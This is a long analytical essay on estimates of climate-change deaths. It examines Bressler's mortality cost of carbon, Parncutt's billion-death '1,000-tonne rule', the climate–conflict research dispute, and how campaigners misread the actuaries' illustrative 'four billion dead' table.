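To estimate deaths in an emergency, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, multiplies the excess death rate by the number of people and the length of time. Suppose one million displaced people suffer 0.5 extra deaths per 10,000 a day for six months:

1,000,000 × 0.5 / 10,000 × 182 days = 9,100 deaths

An extra 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day is a severe crisis, since it would triple the average death rate in sub-Saharan Africa. The toll depends heavily on this rate. It would be about 36,000 with the roughly 2 extra deaths recorded in the Mogadishu camps at their worst, and about 5,500 with the later excess of about 0.3.

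The same calculation for 216 million people gives about two million deaths. Spread over thirty years, that is some 66,000 a year.

This last step is unsound, because the death rate and the number of migrants refer to different groups of people. The rate comes from families who fled war or hunger and arrived in camps. The World Bank's model counts people who move as populations shift over decades, such as a farmer's daughter who takes a job in Cairo because the family's land no longer supports everyone. She may earn more and live longer there than she would have at home. Clement and colleagues themselves describe well-managed migration as a way out of poverty.

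The estimate of two million also leaves out the people most likely to die. The model doesn't count families who spend three months in a tent after a flood, families who cross a border to escape a drought, or people too poor to leave. The true number could therefore be far below two million or above it, and the calculation can't show which.

### Temperature and violence

Warming might also kill people by making wars more common. A failed harvest can leave young men with little to lose by joining an armed group, and heat itself seems to make people more aggressive.

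In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel pooled studies that compare a place with itself at different times, so that lasting differences between countries can't explain the result. They measured changes in climate in standard deviations, each roughly a typical year-to-year swing in a given place. For each standard deviation of extra heat or more extreme rainfall, violence between individuals rose by 4% and conflict between groups by 14%. They expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. If each added another 14%, conflict between groups would become 28–56% more frequent.

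In *One effect to rule them all* (2014), Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 other researchers argued that the review had chosen its studies poorly and combined results that didn't belong together. Many of the studies also covered the same wars. Of 22 studies of modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. Counting overlapping studies as independent evidence makes the average look much more certain than it is. After changing the method, Buhaug and colleagues found the evidence "mixed and inconclusive".

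Hsiang's team replied by alleging five errors. In *Climate and conflict* (2014), Buhaug and Nordkvelle conceded a minor coding error but stood by the criticism. In a larger review in 2015, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel lowered their estimate of the increase in conflict between groups to about 11% per standard deviation of warming.

These results are also hard to apply to 2050 because they mostly measure the effects of unusually hot or dry years, which take people by surprise. Gradual warming may have a smaller effect, since farmers can change crops and governments can prepare over decades. The effect could also be larger if repeated bad years use up savings and weaken the state.

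Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the dispute in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*. They interviewed 11 experts, including Burke and Buhaug from the opposing camps, and then brought them together. The experts agreed that climate has affected armed conflict within countries, but judged poverty and weak states to be much more important. Their estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. They expected the risk to grow with further warming. Two of the participants wrote in New Security Beat that the effect so far has been small.

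Even the 3–20% figure can't be treated as the share due to warming. The geographer Mike Hulme objects in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study blurs "climate" with climate change. A drought that would have been just as severe without greenhouse gas emissions can still help start a war, but the deaths in that war would not be due to warming.

Newer research by the economists Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn helps explain how drought can lead to violence. They found that when rain fails on the grazing lands of African herders, the herders bring their animals into neighbouring farm areas before the harvest, and violence there rises. The effect is weaker where herders have more political power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate, concluded in 2022 that extreme weather had made some conflicts slightly longer,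 worse or more frequent, but that the statistical link was weak. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of violent incidents stayed roughly stable while drought worsened. A single country already at war is a poor test of whether drought causes conflict, but the finding shows that drought doesn't always bring more fighting.

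### Why there is no accepted death toll

Death counts are uncertain even for a well-studied crisis like Somalia's. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* estimates 44,700 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, with a range of 19,400 to 163,800 depending on how many people would have died in normal times. For the drought of 2022–2024, Ouchtar and colleagues estimate 71,100 excess deaths, with a range of 28,200 to 125,100. Children under five account for 91% of these, so most would also belong in a count of deaths from hunger and disease. Neither study estimates how many of the deaths would have happened in a cooler climate.

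Assigning a share of a war's deaths to warming is harder still. The worst drought in Syria's modern records came shortly before its civil war, which has killed roughly half a million people. Some researchers think the drought helped cause the war by pushing farmers into the cities, while others think it mattered little compared with the government's violence. Warming would account for about 25,000 expected deaths if it made the war 5% more likely and none if it made no difference, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

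For this reason the WHO and most other careful studies leave these deaths out, which in practice counts them as zero. That is probably too low, since most of the experts' doubts are about how much climate affects conflict, not whether it does.

Including deaths from armed conflict could more than double the WHO's figure of 250,000 a year, though the size of the addition is a guess. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024. Raising that by the 28–56% from Hsiang and colleagues would add 45,000–90,000 deaths a year. Wars also kill through hunger and disease, and a common rule of thumb is four such deaths for each violent one. Including them would bring the addition to 225,000–450,000 a year.

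But that calculation assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the number of conflicts. A few large wars cause most of the deaths, while the evidence linking weather to violence comes mainly from smaller conflicts. Warming would add far fewer deaths than calculated if it only made cattle raids and local rebellions more common. The expected toll could be far larger if warming made even one war between major powers more likely, a chance that studies of hot years in Africa can't measure.

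## Deaths per tonne of carbon

The estimates so far are of how many people a warmer climate would kill, but two researchers have linked deaths directly to emissions. The economist Daniel Bressler calculated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one death by 2100. Richard Parncutt, a musicologist at the University of Graz in Austria, proposed one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon. Burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon produces 3,667 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the two figures are close. However, Bressler's total is 83 million deaths and Parncutt's is a billion.

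### Adding deaths to an economic model

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) builds on DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that William Nordhaus created in the 1990s. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, which raise the temperature. A damage function, a formula that turns warming into a loss, then lowers economic output. Economists use the model to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. According to Bressler, deaths made up less than 5% of the damage in the 2016 version.

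He added a second damage function, for the death rate:

increase in death rate = β₁ × T + β₂ × T²

Here T is the warming since pre-industrial times, and the squared term lets the harm grow faster than the temperature. The model multiplies the percentage increase in the death rate by the number of deaths the UN expects each year without warming. At 4.1°C the death rate rises by 3.8%. By the end of the century, when about 120 million people a year would die without warming, that adds 4.6 million deaths a year.

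To estimate β₁ and β₂, Bressler searched 100 studies for recent global projections that covered many causes of death and allowed for adaptation. Three came close enough, and he weighted them equally: the WHO's 2014 report, an early version of the study by Carleton and colleagues, and a 2017 study in *Lancet Planetary Health* led by the epidemiologist Antonio Gasparrini. Only the WHO report covered hunger and infectious disease, but Bressler used just its heat figures to make clear what the curve measures. His results therefore include only deaths from heat and cold.

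The three studies have different flaws. The WHO left out the fall in cold deaths and Gasparrini's team assumed no adaptation, which both tend to make the toll too high. Gasparrini's team also covered only about 40% of the world's people, mostly in richer places, which probably makes the toll too low. Dropping either study changes the result little, to one death per 3,690 tonnes without Gasparrini's or one per 4,200 without the WHO's. But the WHO's projections stop in 2050, so the curve for high temperatures comes from only two studies. Bressler's 4.6 million deaths a year are about 42 per 100,000 people, well below the 73 that Carleton and colleagues project for slightly more warming.

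### The effect of one more tonne

The mortality cost of carbon is the number of deaths caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler calculated it for a tonne emitted in 2020 by adding up its effect in every year to 2100:

deaths per tonne = sum over all years of (added deaths per degree × added degrees per tonne)

He did this for two emissions paths. The first is the standard DICE baseline, with weak climate policy. The second is the optimal path in DICE when the added deaths are counted, in which the world stops emitting carbon dioxide by 2050.

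| | Path to 4.1°C | Path to 2.4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Added deaths, 2020–2100 | 83 million | 9 million |
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 per added death | 4,434 tonnes | 9,318 tonnes |

The totals differ so much because deaths barely increase with warming at first, then increase steeply. Warming of up to 2°C causes around 100,000 deaths a year, while warming of 4°C causes more than four million.

Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 will still be warming the planet at the end of the century, when each extra fraction of a degree does the most harm. On the path to 4.1°C of warming, a million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050, 40 between 2096 and 2100, and 226 in total by 2100.

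An average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime, so 4,434 tonnes are the lifetime emissions of about 3.5 Americans, or of 146 Nigerians. News reports turned this into the claim that three or four Americans emit enough to kill one person. The comparison assumes that all those emissions happen in 2020, but a tonne emitted in 2060 has only forty years to do harm before the count stops in 2100. According to Columbia Climate School's *More Carbon Emissions Will Kill More People. Here’s How Many*, Bressler advised people not to take the personal figures "too personally", because a person's emissions depend heavily on where they live.

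When Bressler put a money value on the deaths, the social cost of carbon rose from $37 to $258 a tonne. The higher figure depends on the value of a year of life, which he set at four times the world's average yearly consumption per person. If that value is equal to average consumption, the cost is $135, and if it is sixteen times as much, the cost is $789. The count of deaths doesn't depend on this value, and it doesn't discount later deaths.

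### Doubts about Bressler's figures

The uncertainty is large enough to change the sign of the result. In the high estimate for the 4.1°C path, every 1,475 tonnes emitted causes one death. In the low estimate, an extra tonne reduces deaths, because milder winters save more people than heat kills. These limits are approximate, since the three studies define their high and low estimates differently.

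The baseline is also too hot to be a central case today. Hausfather's figure for current policies is 2.9°C in 2100, which is nearer to Bressler's lower path than to his higher one. Because deaths in Bressler's model rise steeply with temperature, the toll at 2.9°C would be much closer to 9 million than to 83 million.

Bressler acknowledged that his figure could be "a vast underestimate", since it leaves out hunger, disease, floods and war. Those omissions are a reason to expect a higher total, but they can't show how much higher.

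### Lives saved by company pledges

Later researchers have used similar damage functions to study much smaller changes in emissions. *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (Baldassare, Lute and colleagues, 2025) examined the climate pledges of 3,084 companies. It compared the warming expected if each company keeps its pledge with the warming expected if its emissions stay at their 2023 level until 2049, using a simple climate model. It then converted the difference into deaths with a damage function from a 2025 study, which had adapted country-level curves by Bressler and others, instead of assuming one death per 4,434 tonnes.

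If every company kept its pledge, there would be over 4.4 million fewer temperature-related deaths by 2100. More than 92% of the companies would each prevent at least one death. The largest polluters would each lower the world's temperature by about a thousandth of a degree, and companies emitting 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year would each lower it by about a hundred-millionth of a degree.

An effect that small can be real as an average even though nobody could observe it or identify the person saved, just as one more car on the roads slightly raises the expected number of accidents. The total is less certain, because Baldassare and colleagues assume that the link between temperature and deaths will stay as it was in the past, although people will probably become better protected. They also count both the fuel a company burns and the emissions from electricity it buys, so they can count the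 same tonne twice if a power station and its customer are both in the sample.

### How Parncutt reached a billion

Parncutt worked in the other direction, choosing a total number of deaths and dividing the emissions by it. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt, 2019) starts from the fairly standard scientific estimate that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon, counted from the start of industrialisation, warms the world by about 2°C. By 2022, people had burned roughly 0.6 trillion tonnes, and the world had warmed by about 1.2°C.

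To estimate the deaths, he began with the roughly ten million people who die each year for reasons linked to poverty, such as hunger, curable disease, violence and polluted air. He then considered how many deaths 2°C of warming might add.

| Case | Assumption | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Likely best case | Poverty deaths rise by 30% for a century | 3 million × 100 years = 300 million |
| Likely worst case | Several disasters each kill about 10 million people a year for a century | 3 billion |
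| Middle | Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale | √(300 million × 3 billion) ≈ 950 million |

The best case, 300 million deaths, assumes that people adapt well, with better farming, medicine and diplomacy. To support the figure, Parncutt notes that outdoor air pollution kills about three million people a year, which would add up to 300 million over a century. This comparison shows a toll of that size is possible, but it is not evidence that warming will cause one.

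For the worst case, he lists dangers including famine in Africa, vanishing glaciers, the loss of pollinating insects, new pandemics and nuclear war. He suggests that at least one of them could kill a billion people by itself, and settles on a total of three billion deaths, about 30% of the future population.

Because the two cases differ tenfold, he takes the logarithmic midpoint, about 1 billion, which is about three times the low figure and a third of the high one. The ordinary midpoint would be 1.65 billion. He gives about a two-in-three chance that the true number lies between 300 million and 3 billion. He also calls the 1 billion an "expected value", but the average of the distribution he describes is about 1.9 billion, because the worst outcomes pull it up.

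The 1,000-tonne rule is one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, with a range of 300 to 3,000 tonnes. It comes from dividing a trillion tonnes of carbon by a billion deaths. About half of the deaths would occur this century and the rest later.

Parncutt also reaches a billion deaths by assuming that warming doubles deaths from poverty for a century, or raises them by half for two centuries. Parncutt assumes the size of the increase rather than calculating it, so these are two ways of writing the same total.

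The calculation also keeps poverty deaths at ten million a year, although Parncutt expects them to fall without warming. His paper reports that deaths of children under five fell from over 12 million in 1990 to 7.6 million in 2010. If development halved poverty deaths, a 30% increase would add 1.5 million deaths a year, and the best case would drop to 150 million. The WHO's projections for hunger and disease fall over time for the same reason.

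### From one estimate to a "consensus"

The estimate of a billion deaths became widely known through *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (Pearce and Parncutt, 2023). Pearce and Parncutt applied the rule of one death per thousand tonnes of carbon to individual projects and policies. Australia's Carmichael coal mine, for example, holds about three billion tonnes of carbon, so by that rule burning all of it would kill three million people. They also argued that governments should close any industry that kills more people than it employs.

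The paper's summary says that "several studies are consistent with" the rule. Pearce went further in a press release from Western University, where he spoke of "the scientific consensus of the 1000-ton rule", and the university said that a review of more than 180 articles had found the literature converging on it. Pearce repeated the claim of consensus in The Conversation's *COP28*.

Very few of those articles estimate deaths per tonne. Apart from Parncutt's own work, Pearce and Parncutt base the claim of agreement mainly on three sources.

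John Nolt, an American philosopher, estimated in 2011 that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two people. Under the 1,000-tonne rule, the same emissions kill about half a person. But Nolt counted people who suffer as well as those who die, over the next thousand years. He also started by assuming billions of victims, so his figure, too, depends on an assumed total.

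The next argument is based on research on the human climate niche. About two billion people would live outside the niche at 2°C, so a billion would die if warming eventually killed half of them. That fraction is an assumption, and Xu and colleagues did not present their results as a forecast of migration, let alone deaths.

Bressler's study is the only one of the three that estimates deaths from data on deaths. It covers deaths from ordinary heat and cold, and extreme humid heat, at a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C, is only one of the reasons Bressler gives for the steep curve. Pearce and Parncutt mistakenly describe the study as covering only that extreme heat, which makes his figure look like a small part of a total that could include many more deaths from other causes.

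The paper is also inconsistent about the death toll. It states that every tenth of a degree of warming will kill 100 million people, but at one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, with a trillion tonnes causing 2°C of warming, a tenth of a degree would kill 50 million.

### Lynas's criticism and Parncutt's defence

In 2023 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, read out the billion figure in a BBC interview and called the deaths "effectively locked in". Mark Lynas, a British author of books on climate change who supports both groups, looked up the source and published a detailed criticism that October.

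Lynas objected mainly that Parncutt's best and worst cases, 300 million and 3 billion deaths, are guesses. Parncutt lists many real dangers and cites research on them, but gives no death toll from that research from which either number could be derived. Putting both numbers into a probability distribution "can only generate another guess as an output", Lynas wrote. He also pointed out that the billion in the 2023 paper came from Parncutt's own earlier article. He mentioned that neither author was a climate scientist, but admitted that this was arguably a personal attack. He worried that activists might risk prison, or defend themselves in court, because they trusted a figure that would not hold up under questioning.

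Parncutt had answered part of this in advance. In his 2019 article, he calls the method "semi-quantitative" and assumes that "a very rough estimate is better than none at all". He argues that studies that add up deaths from single causes can be precise about a small part of the problem and miss most of it. Researchers leave out war, mass displacement and ecosystem collapse because they are hard to model, and readers mistake the partial total for the full one.

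That is a fair objection to figures such as the WHO's, but it doesn't make a billion a good estimate. Physicists make useful rough calculations by multiplying quantities they know approximately, but how much warming raises the death rate among the poor is unknown, and Parncutt supplies that number himself. Giving a wide range is more honest than giving a single figure, but the ends of his range are guesses too. Lynas's charge of false precision applies better to the talk of a consensus than to the 2019 article, in which Parncutt states the uncertainty openly.

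Parncutt's web page *A billion deaths from global warming?* (2023, updated January 2024) repeats the estimate and lists more than 180 news reports about it from over 32 countries. Two months after the update, Parncutt (2024) argued in *Modeling climate mortality* that death toll predictions could help with security planning and with lawsuits against fossil fuel companies.

Others made the claim stronger as they repeated it. The University of Auckland's *How to avoid a billion climate deaths* (2024) gives the rule as one death per thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide, not carbon, and says that 180 papers had "confirmed" it. Under that version, a trillion tonnes of carbon would kill 3.7 billion people, because each tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Hallam has also promoted the actuaries' still larger figures, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026).

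### Why similar figures give different totals

Parncutt's estimate of a billion deaths is twelve times Bressler's 83 million, even though it is for half as much warming. Compared with Bressler's estimate for 2.4°C, which is closer to Parncutt's 2°C, it is about a hundred times as large.

The main reason is that the two figures per tonne measure different things. Parncutt divides all the deaths by all the carbon, which gives an average. Bressler measures the effect of one more tonne on top of everything else people emit. A proper comparison needs an average for Bressler too. At Parncutt's rate of 2°C per trillion tonnes of carbon, 4.1°C of warming takes about 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dividing that by 83 million deaths gives one death per 90,000 tonnes.

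| Tonnes of carbon dioxide per death | Bressler, 4.1°C | Bressler, 2.4°C | Parncutt, 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more tonne, emitted in 2020 | 4,434 | 9,318 | 3,667 |
| Average over all tonnes | about 90,000 | about 490,000 | 3,667 |

The averages are rough, because other gases also warm the planet and Bressler leaves out deaths before 2020. Still, the averages differ from Parncutt's by factors of about 25 and 130, so the estimates nearly agree only in the first row.

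An extra tonne can cause more deaths than the average tonne because deaths in Bressler's model rise faster as the world gets hotter. The first two degrees of warming cause about 100,000 deaths a year and the next two about four million. An extra tonne slightly raises the final temperature, at a level of warming where each fraction of a degree kills many people. The average also includes the emissions that caused the first two degrees, which kill far fewer.

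Bressler and Parncutt also count deaths over different periods, which widens the gap between their estimates. Bressler stops counting in 2100, so a tonne emitted in 2020 has eighty years to cause deaths, while one emitted in 2095 has five. Late emissions therefore lower the average number of deaths per tonne, though they will go on warming the world after 2100. Parncutt counts for one to two centuries, so about half of his billion deaths fall outside Bressler's period. Without them, his total would still be about 500 million, six times Bressler's higher total. The rest of the difference comes from the assumed death rates and from the causes that Bressler excludes.

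Even so, Bressler's figure for one more tonne is hard to reconcile with his totals. By Parncutt's conversion, a million tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about half a millionth of a degree. In Bressler's results, those million tonnes cause eight deaths a year at the end of the century. At that rate, a full degree would cause about 15 million deaths a year, more than three times the 4.6 million that 4.1 degrees of warming cause in the same model. Even where deaths rise most steeply with temperature, another degree should add no more than about four million a year. This approximate check suggests that the model implies roughly one death per 15,000 tonnes, in which case the two figures per tonne don't agree at all.

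Even if the figure of 4,434 tonnes is right, it doesn't confirm the 1,000-tonne rule. It assumes warming of 4.1°C, and the figure for the cooler path is more than twice as large. Parncutt's range, converted to carbon dioxide, runs from 1,100 to 11,000 tonnes, so almost any result within that tenfold range would have seemed to support the rule.

Agreement between the two figures would also be a problem for Parncutt. Bressler counts only deaths from heat and cold, while the rule is meant to cover every cause. If both figures were right and used the same kind of tonne, heat and cold would cause 83% of the deaths, and hunger, disease, floods and war together would cause the other 17%. Parncutt believes nearly the opposite, and writes that studies of temperature "may be ignoring the main drivers".

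A government considering a new coal mine needs to know how many deaths each extra tonne of carbon would cause, while anyone estimating the century's total needs the average per tonne. The same figure works for both only if deaths rise in proportion to emissions, and Parncutt doesn't expect that beyond the first trillion tonnes. He suggests that burning all five trillion tonnes of accessible carbon would kill most or all of humanity, which works out at one death per 500 tonnes.

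## Worst cases and the expected number of deaths

Some death tolls in public debate are larger than Parncutt's billion. An appendix to *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, contains the figures of two billion deaths at 2°C of warming and four billion at 3°C. The report does not predict either toll, but since 2025 campaigners and some commentators have described both as predictions by actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds.

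### The table behind the four billion

Trust and colleagues propose that governments manage climate risk the way insurers manage the risk of insolvency. An insurer's risk committee rates each danger by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Their appendix provides a scale of severity for rating dangers to the whole world.

| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1% or more | Over 80 million (1%) | Below 1.5°C, with limited overshoot |
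| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million (5%) | 1.5°C, after an overshoot |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million (10%) | Limited to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion (25%) | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion (50%) | 3°C or more |

Each column is a separate scale. Two billion deaths and 2°C of warming both count as "catastrophic", but the table doesn't link them as cause and effect. The caption calls the definitions "illustrative", and a note adds that such a table is "not a prediction or central scenario". A later clarification on the web page for IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* compares the table to a hospital scale on which a very high temperature and a failing organ both count as critical, even though one doesn't necessarily cause the other.

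Reading across the rows gives absurd results, such as at least 80 million deaths even if warming stayed below 1.5°C. Trust and colleagues rate today's warming of about 1.3°C as "severe" and today's deaths as "limited", which makes sense only if the columns are independent. They also left deaths out of their trial assessment of the world's risks because they found very little research on large-scale loss of life.

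The death figures are round percentages of eight billion people. Spratt, an Australian climate writer who checked the claim in August 2026, thinks the team copied the percentages from the GDP column. Another possible source is *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and co-authors, from which Trust and colleagues say they adapted their scale. That paper defines "global decimation risk" as the chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population, and sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 25%. These are definitions, and Kemp confirmed to a colleague of Spratt's that the paper does not forecast deaths.

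### From "could" to "will"

The press release from IFoA (2025) led with a possible 50% loss of GDP between 2070 and 2090, as did The Guardian's *Report by risk experts says previous assessments ignored severe effects*. The article later reported that at 3°C or more by 2050 "there could be more than 4 billion deaths", then cited Sandy Trust, the lead author, as saying that there was no realistic plan to avoid "this scenario". The press release had used nearly the same words about crossing tipping points, thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself.

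Others left out the word "could". *4 Billion Dead* (2026), an article by the British press-criticism group Media Lens, lists two billion deaths as the report's "starkest conclusion" and complains that most newspapers ignored it. A column on the website Meer moved the four billion deaths from 3°C in 2050 to 3.7°C in 2100. Another columnist, Santa Barbara, combined a $10 trillion economic loss from one row with two billion deaths from the next.

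Roger Hallam went furthest, founding a campaign called 4 Billion Dead in early 2026, according to ZNetwork. In 2019 he had told the BBC that science predicted six billion deaths this century, but Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* found no support for this claim in published studies. In *The 4 Billion Dead September International Public Call*, Hallam (2026) attributes the four billion figure to "the British insurance industry", but the IFoA is a professional body and its report gives only the authors' views. The campaign's website, *There are no words*, reproduces the table and claims that the world is on track for 3°C of warming by 2050.

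According to climatetippingpoints.info, Hallam has also said that a court trying Just Stop Oil activists treated four billion deaths at 3°C as an "agreed fact". In an English criminal trial, an agreed fact is one that neither side disputes, so this would not mean that the court examined the evidence.

### The checks of August 2026

David Armstrong McKay, a climate scientist at the University of Sussex, asked one of the report's authors about the figures for his post on climatetippingpoints.info. The author agreed that they were not based on any specific scientific analysis. Armstrong McKay concludes that they are at most expert guesses at a worst case, one of many possible outcomes of 3°C of warming. Campaigners had treated them as the expected result.

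Spratt calculates that if the world reaches 2°C around 2040, two billion deaths by then would mean about 130 million a year, more than twice the current annual number of deaths from all causes. He calls that "simply not credible". He is more open to billions of deaths at 3°C as a worst case, but partly because he scales up Parncutt's range, whose upper and lower limits are assumptions.

The GDP figures can't support the death figures either, because losing a given share of income doesn't mean losing the same share of people. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, points out that death rates in the United States fell for almost all ages between 1930 and 1933, in the worst years of the Great Depression. The United States was a rich country with plenty of food, though, and a similar slump could be far deadlier in Niger.

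The actuaries' next report, *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, January 2026), examines how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. It warns that mass mortality is likely if warming goes unchecked, but it gives no number of deaths and doesn't explain the earlier death figures. It still calls warming of more than 2°C by 2050 "catastrophic" and more than 3°C "extreme", so a reader who remembers the old table could easily take "catastrophic warming is likely" to mean that two billion deaths are likely.

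The new report, *Parasol Lost*, calls 3°C of warming by 2050 a low-probability scenario. In 2025 the same team rated it "possible to likely", which on its own scale means a chance of between 40% and 90%. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far and would have to warm by nearly 0.7°C per decade to reach 3°C by 2050, about two and a half times the recent rate of 0.27°C. On Hausfather's current-policy path, the world doesn't pass 3°C until around 2110.

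### How many people could a hotter world support?

Remarks by some senior climate scientists seem to support death tolls in the billions. In 2019 Johan Rockström, now director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, told the Guardian that he found it hard to see how a world 4°C warmer could support eight billion people, "or maybe even half of that". The newspaper first printed "a billion" instead of "eight billion" and later corrected it. In 2009 Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the institute's founder, told a conference that about 5°C of warming could cut the number of people the planet can support to below one billion.

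These are expert judgements about carrying capacity, the number of people the Earth could support over the long term, and neither man presented a calculation. They deserve some weight, because both scientists know a great deal about how different such a planet would be. But carrying capacity also depends on farming methods, diets and trade, and it has risen greatly as these have changed.

Even a correct figure for carrying capacity would not be a death toll, because a population can also shrink when fewer children are born. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about 30% smaller than the one before, so after two generations about half as many children are born each year, even if no one dies early. Fertility is already below that level in much of Europe and East Asia.

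The speed of the change therefore matters as much as its size. If the planet's capacity fell to four billion within a decade, billions of people would die, but over two centuries lower birth rates and migration could account for most of the decline in population. Some damage would be slow. Spratt notes that the seas might take a thousand years to finish rising after 3°C of warming, though harvests could fail much sooner.

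### The case for studying worst cases

Nobody has a sound estimate of billions of deaths, but that doesn't rule out such a toll. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and ten co-authors, including Rockström and Schellnhuber, argue that researchers have neglected the question. They cite an analysis showing that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mention warming of 3°C or more far less often than its probability would justify. They suggest that this is partly because of the focus on the Paris targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly because scientists don't want to seem alarmist.

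Kemp and co-authors mainly argue that some harms could set off others. A drought in several exporting countries might lead to export bans, then to hunger and unrest in importing countries, and then to a war that blocks relief. Studies that estimate each cause of death separately miss these chains. Warming could also leave the world less able to recover from an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic. Kemp and co-authors don't put a probability on any of this. They propose a research programme on extreme outcomes, including how societies might break down.

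Actuaries have a practical reason to agree. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, and nuclear plants must withstand hazards expected once in 10,000 years, according to Trust and colleagues. Insurers also use reverse stress tests, which start from bankruptcy and work backwards to find what could cause it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how likely they are to cause bankruptcy, because the analyst assumes the bankruptcy at the start.

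Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in 2022 that researchers had, if anything, studied extreme warming too much, since thousands of papers used the implausible RCP8.5 scenario. Both sides are partly right, because many studies fed very high temperatures into models of crops or heat deaths, but very few examined what a society under that much strain would do. Kemp and co-authors want the second kind of study, which researchers can do for 3°C of warming as well as for 5°C.

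### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known theoretical reason to worry about extremes in a 2009 paper. It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part far from the centre. Extreme values soon become almost impossible in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve of people's heights, but become rarer much more slowly in a fat-tailed one.

Take climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's central estimate is 3°C, with a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Both a thin-tailed bell curve and a fat-tailed curve can match those two numbers. One fat-tailed curve that does so is:

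chance that sensitivity exceeds S = 0.5 × (3 / S)^4.5

| Climate sensitivity above | Thin-tailed curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 5°C | 5% | 5% |
| 6°C | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 8°C | 0.002% | 0.6% |

At 8°C the two curves differ by a factor of 300, and the IPCC's two numbers can't show which is right.

The effect on expected deaths depends on whether the death toll grows faster with warming than the probability shrinks. On the fat-tailed curve, twice as much warming is about 23 times less likely. If it would also kill more than 23 times as many people, the hotter outcome adds more to the expected toll than the milder one. This is quite possible, because yearly deaths in Bressler's model rise about fortyfold between 2°C and 4°C of warming.

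Weitzman showed that under some assumptions the expected loss of welfare is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". The expected number of deaths can't be infinite, because each person can die only once. Nordhaus, the creator of DICE, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People would also see extreme warming coming over decades, and could cut emissions faster or try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

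Very high climate sensitivity is also now considered less likely than when Weitzman wrote. He used a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C, whereas the IPCC now puts a 5% chance on one above 5°C. This doesn't undermine his general argument that an average that ignores rare outcomes can be far too low, and that data on ordinary outcomes can't show by how much.

### Do the known routes lead to collapse?

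John Halstead, a British researcher who studies threats to humanity's long-term future, reviewed the evidence in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). He looked for ways warming could end civilisation and found none that the evidence supports. Most crop projections, for example, show the world growing more food than today despite warming, because other factors raise yields. The Earth was also more than 10°C hotter around 50 million years ago, and mammals flourished. Halstead struggled to get his estimate of the direct risk of human extinction above 1 in 100,000.

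The routes to mass death that other researchers describe also seem unlikely to kill a billion people by 2100, which would take an average of about 13 million deaths a year from now on. The projection by Carleton and colleagues for heat and cold, which assumes high emissions and slow economic growth, reaches nine million deaths a year only at the end of the century. Mass famine would require either a far larger loss of food than crop models project or a breakdown of trade.

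Halstead's argument is weaker against the chains of events that worry Kemp. The mammals of 50 million years ago didn't depend on wheat, ports or nuclear-armed governments, and the climate then changed much more slowly. A search for known routes can't rule out one that nobody has studied, but the possibility of such a route isn't evidence for any particular probability. People have also often overcome dangers that looked unmanageable in theory.

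In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that climate change had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. By this he meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He found no known mechanism that would probably cause either, so the figure mostly reflects his uncertainty about what science has missed. In 2024 he wrote that the risk looked lower because the most extreme emissions and climate sensitivities had become less likely.

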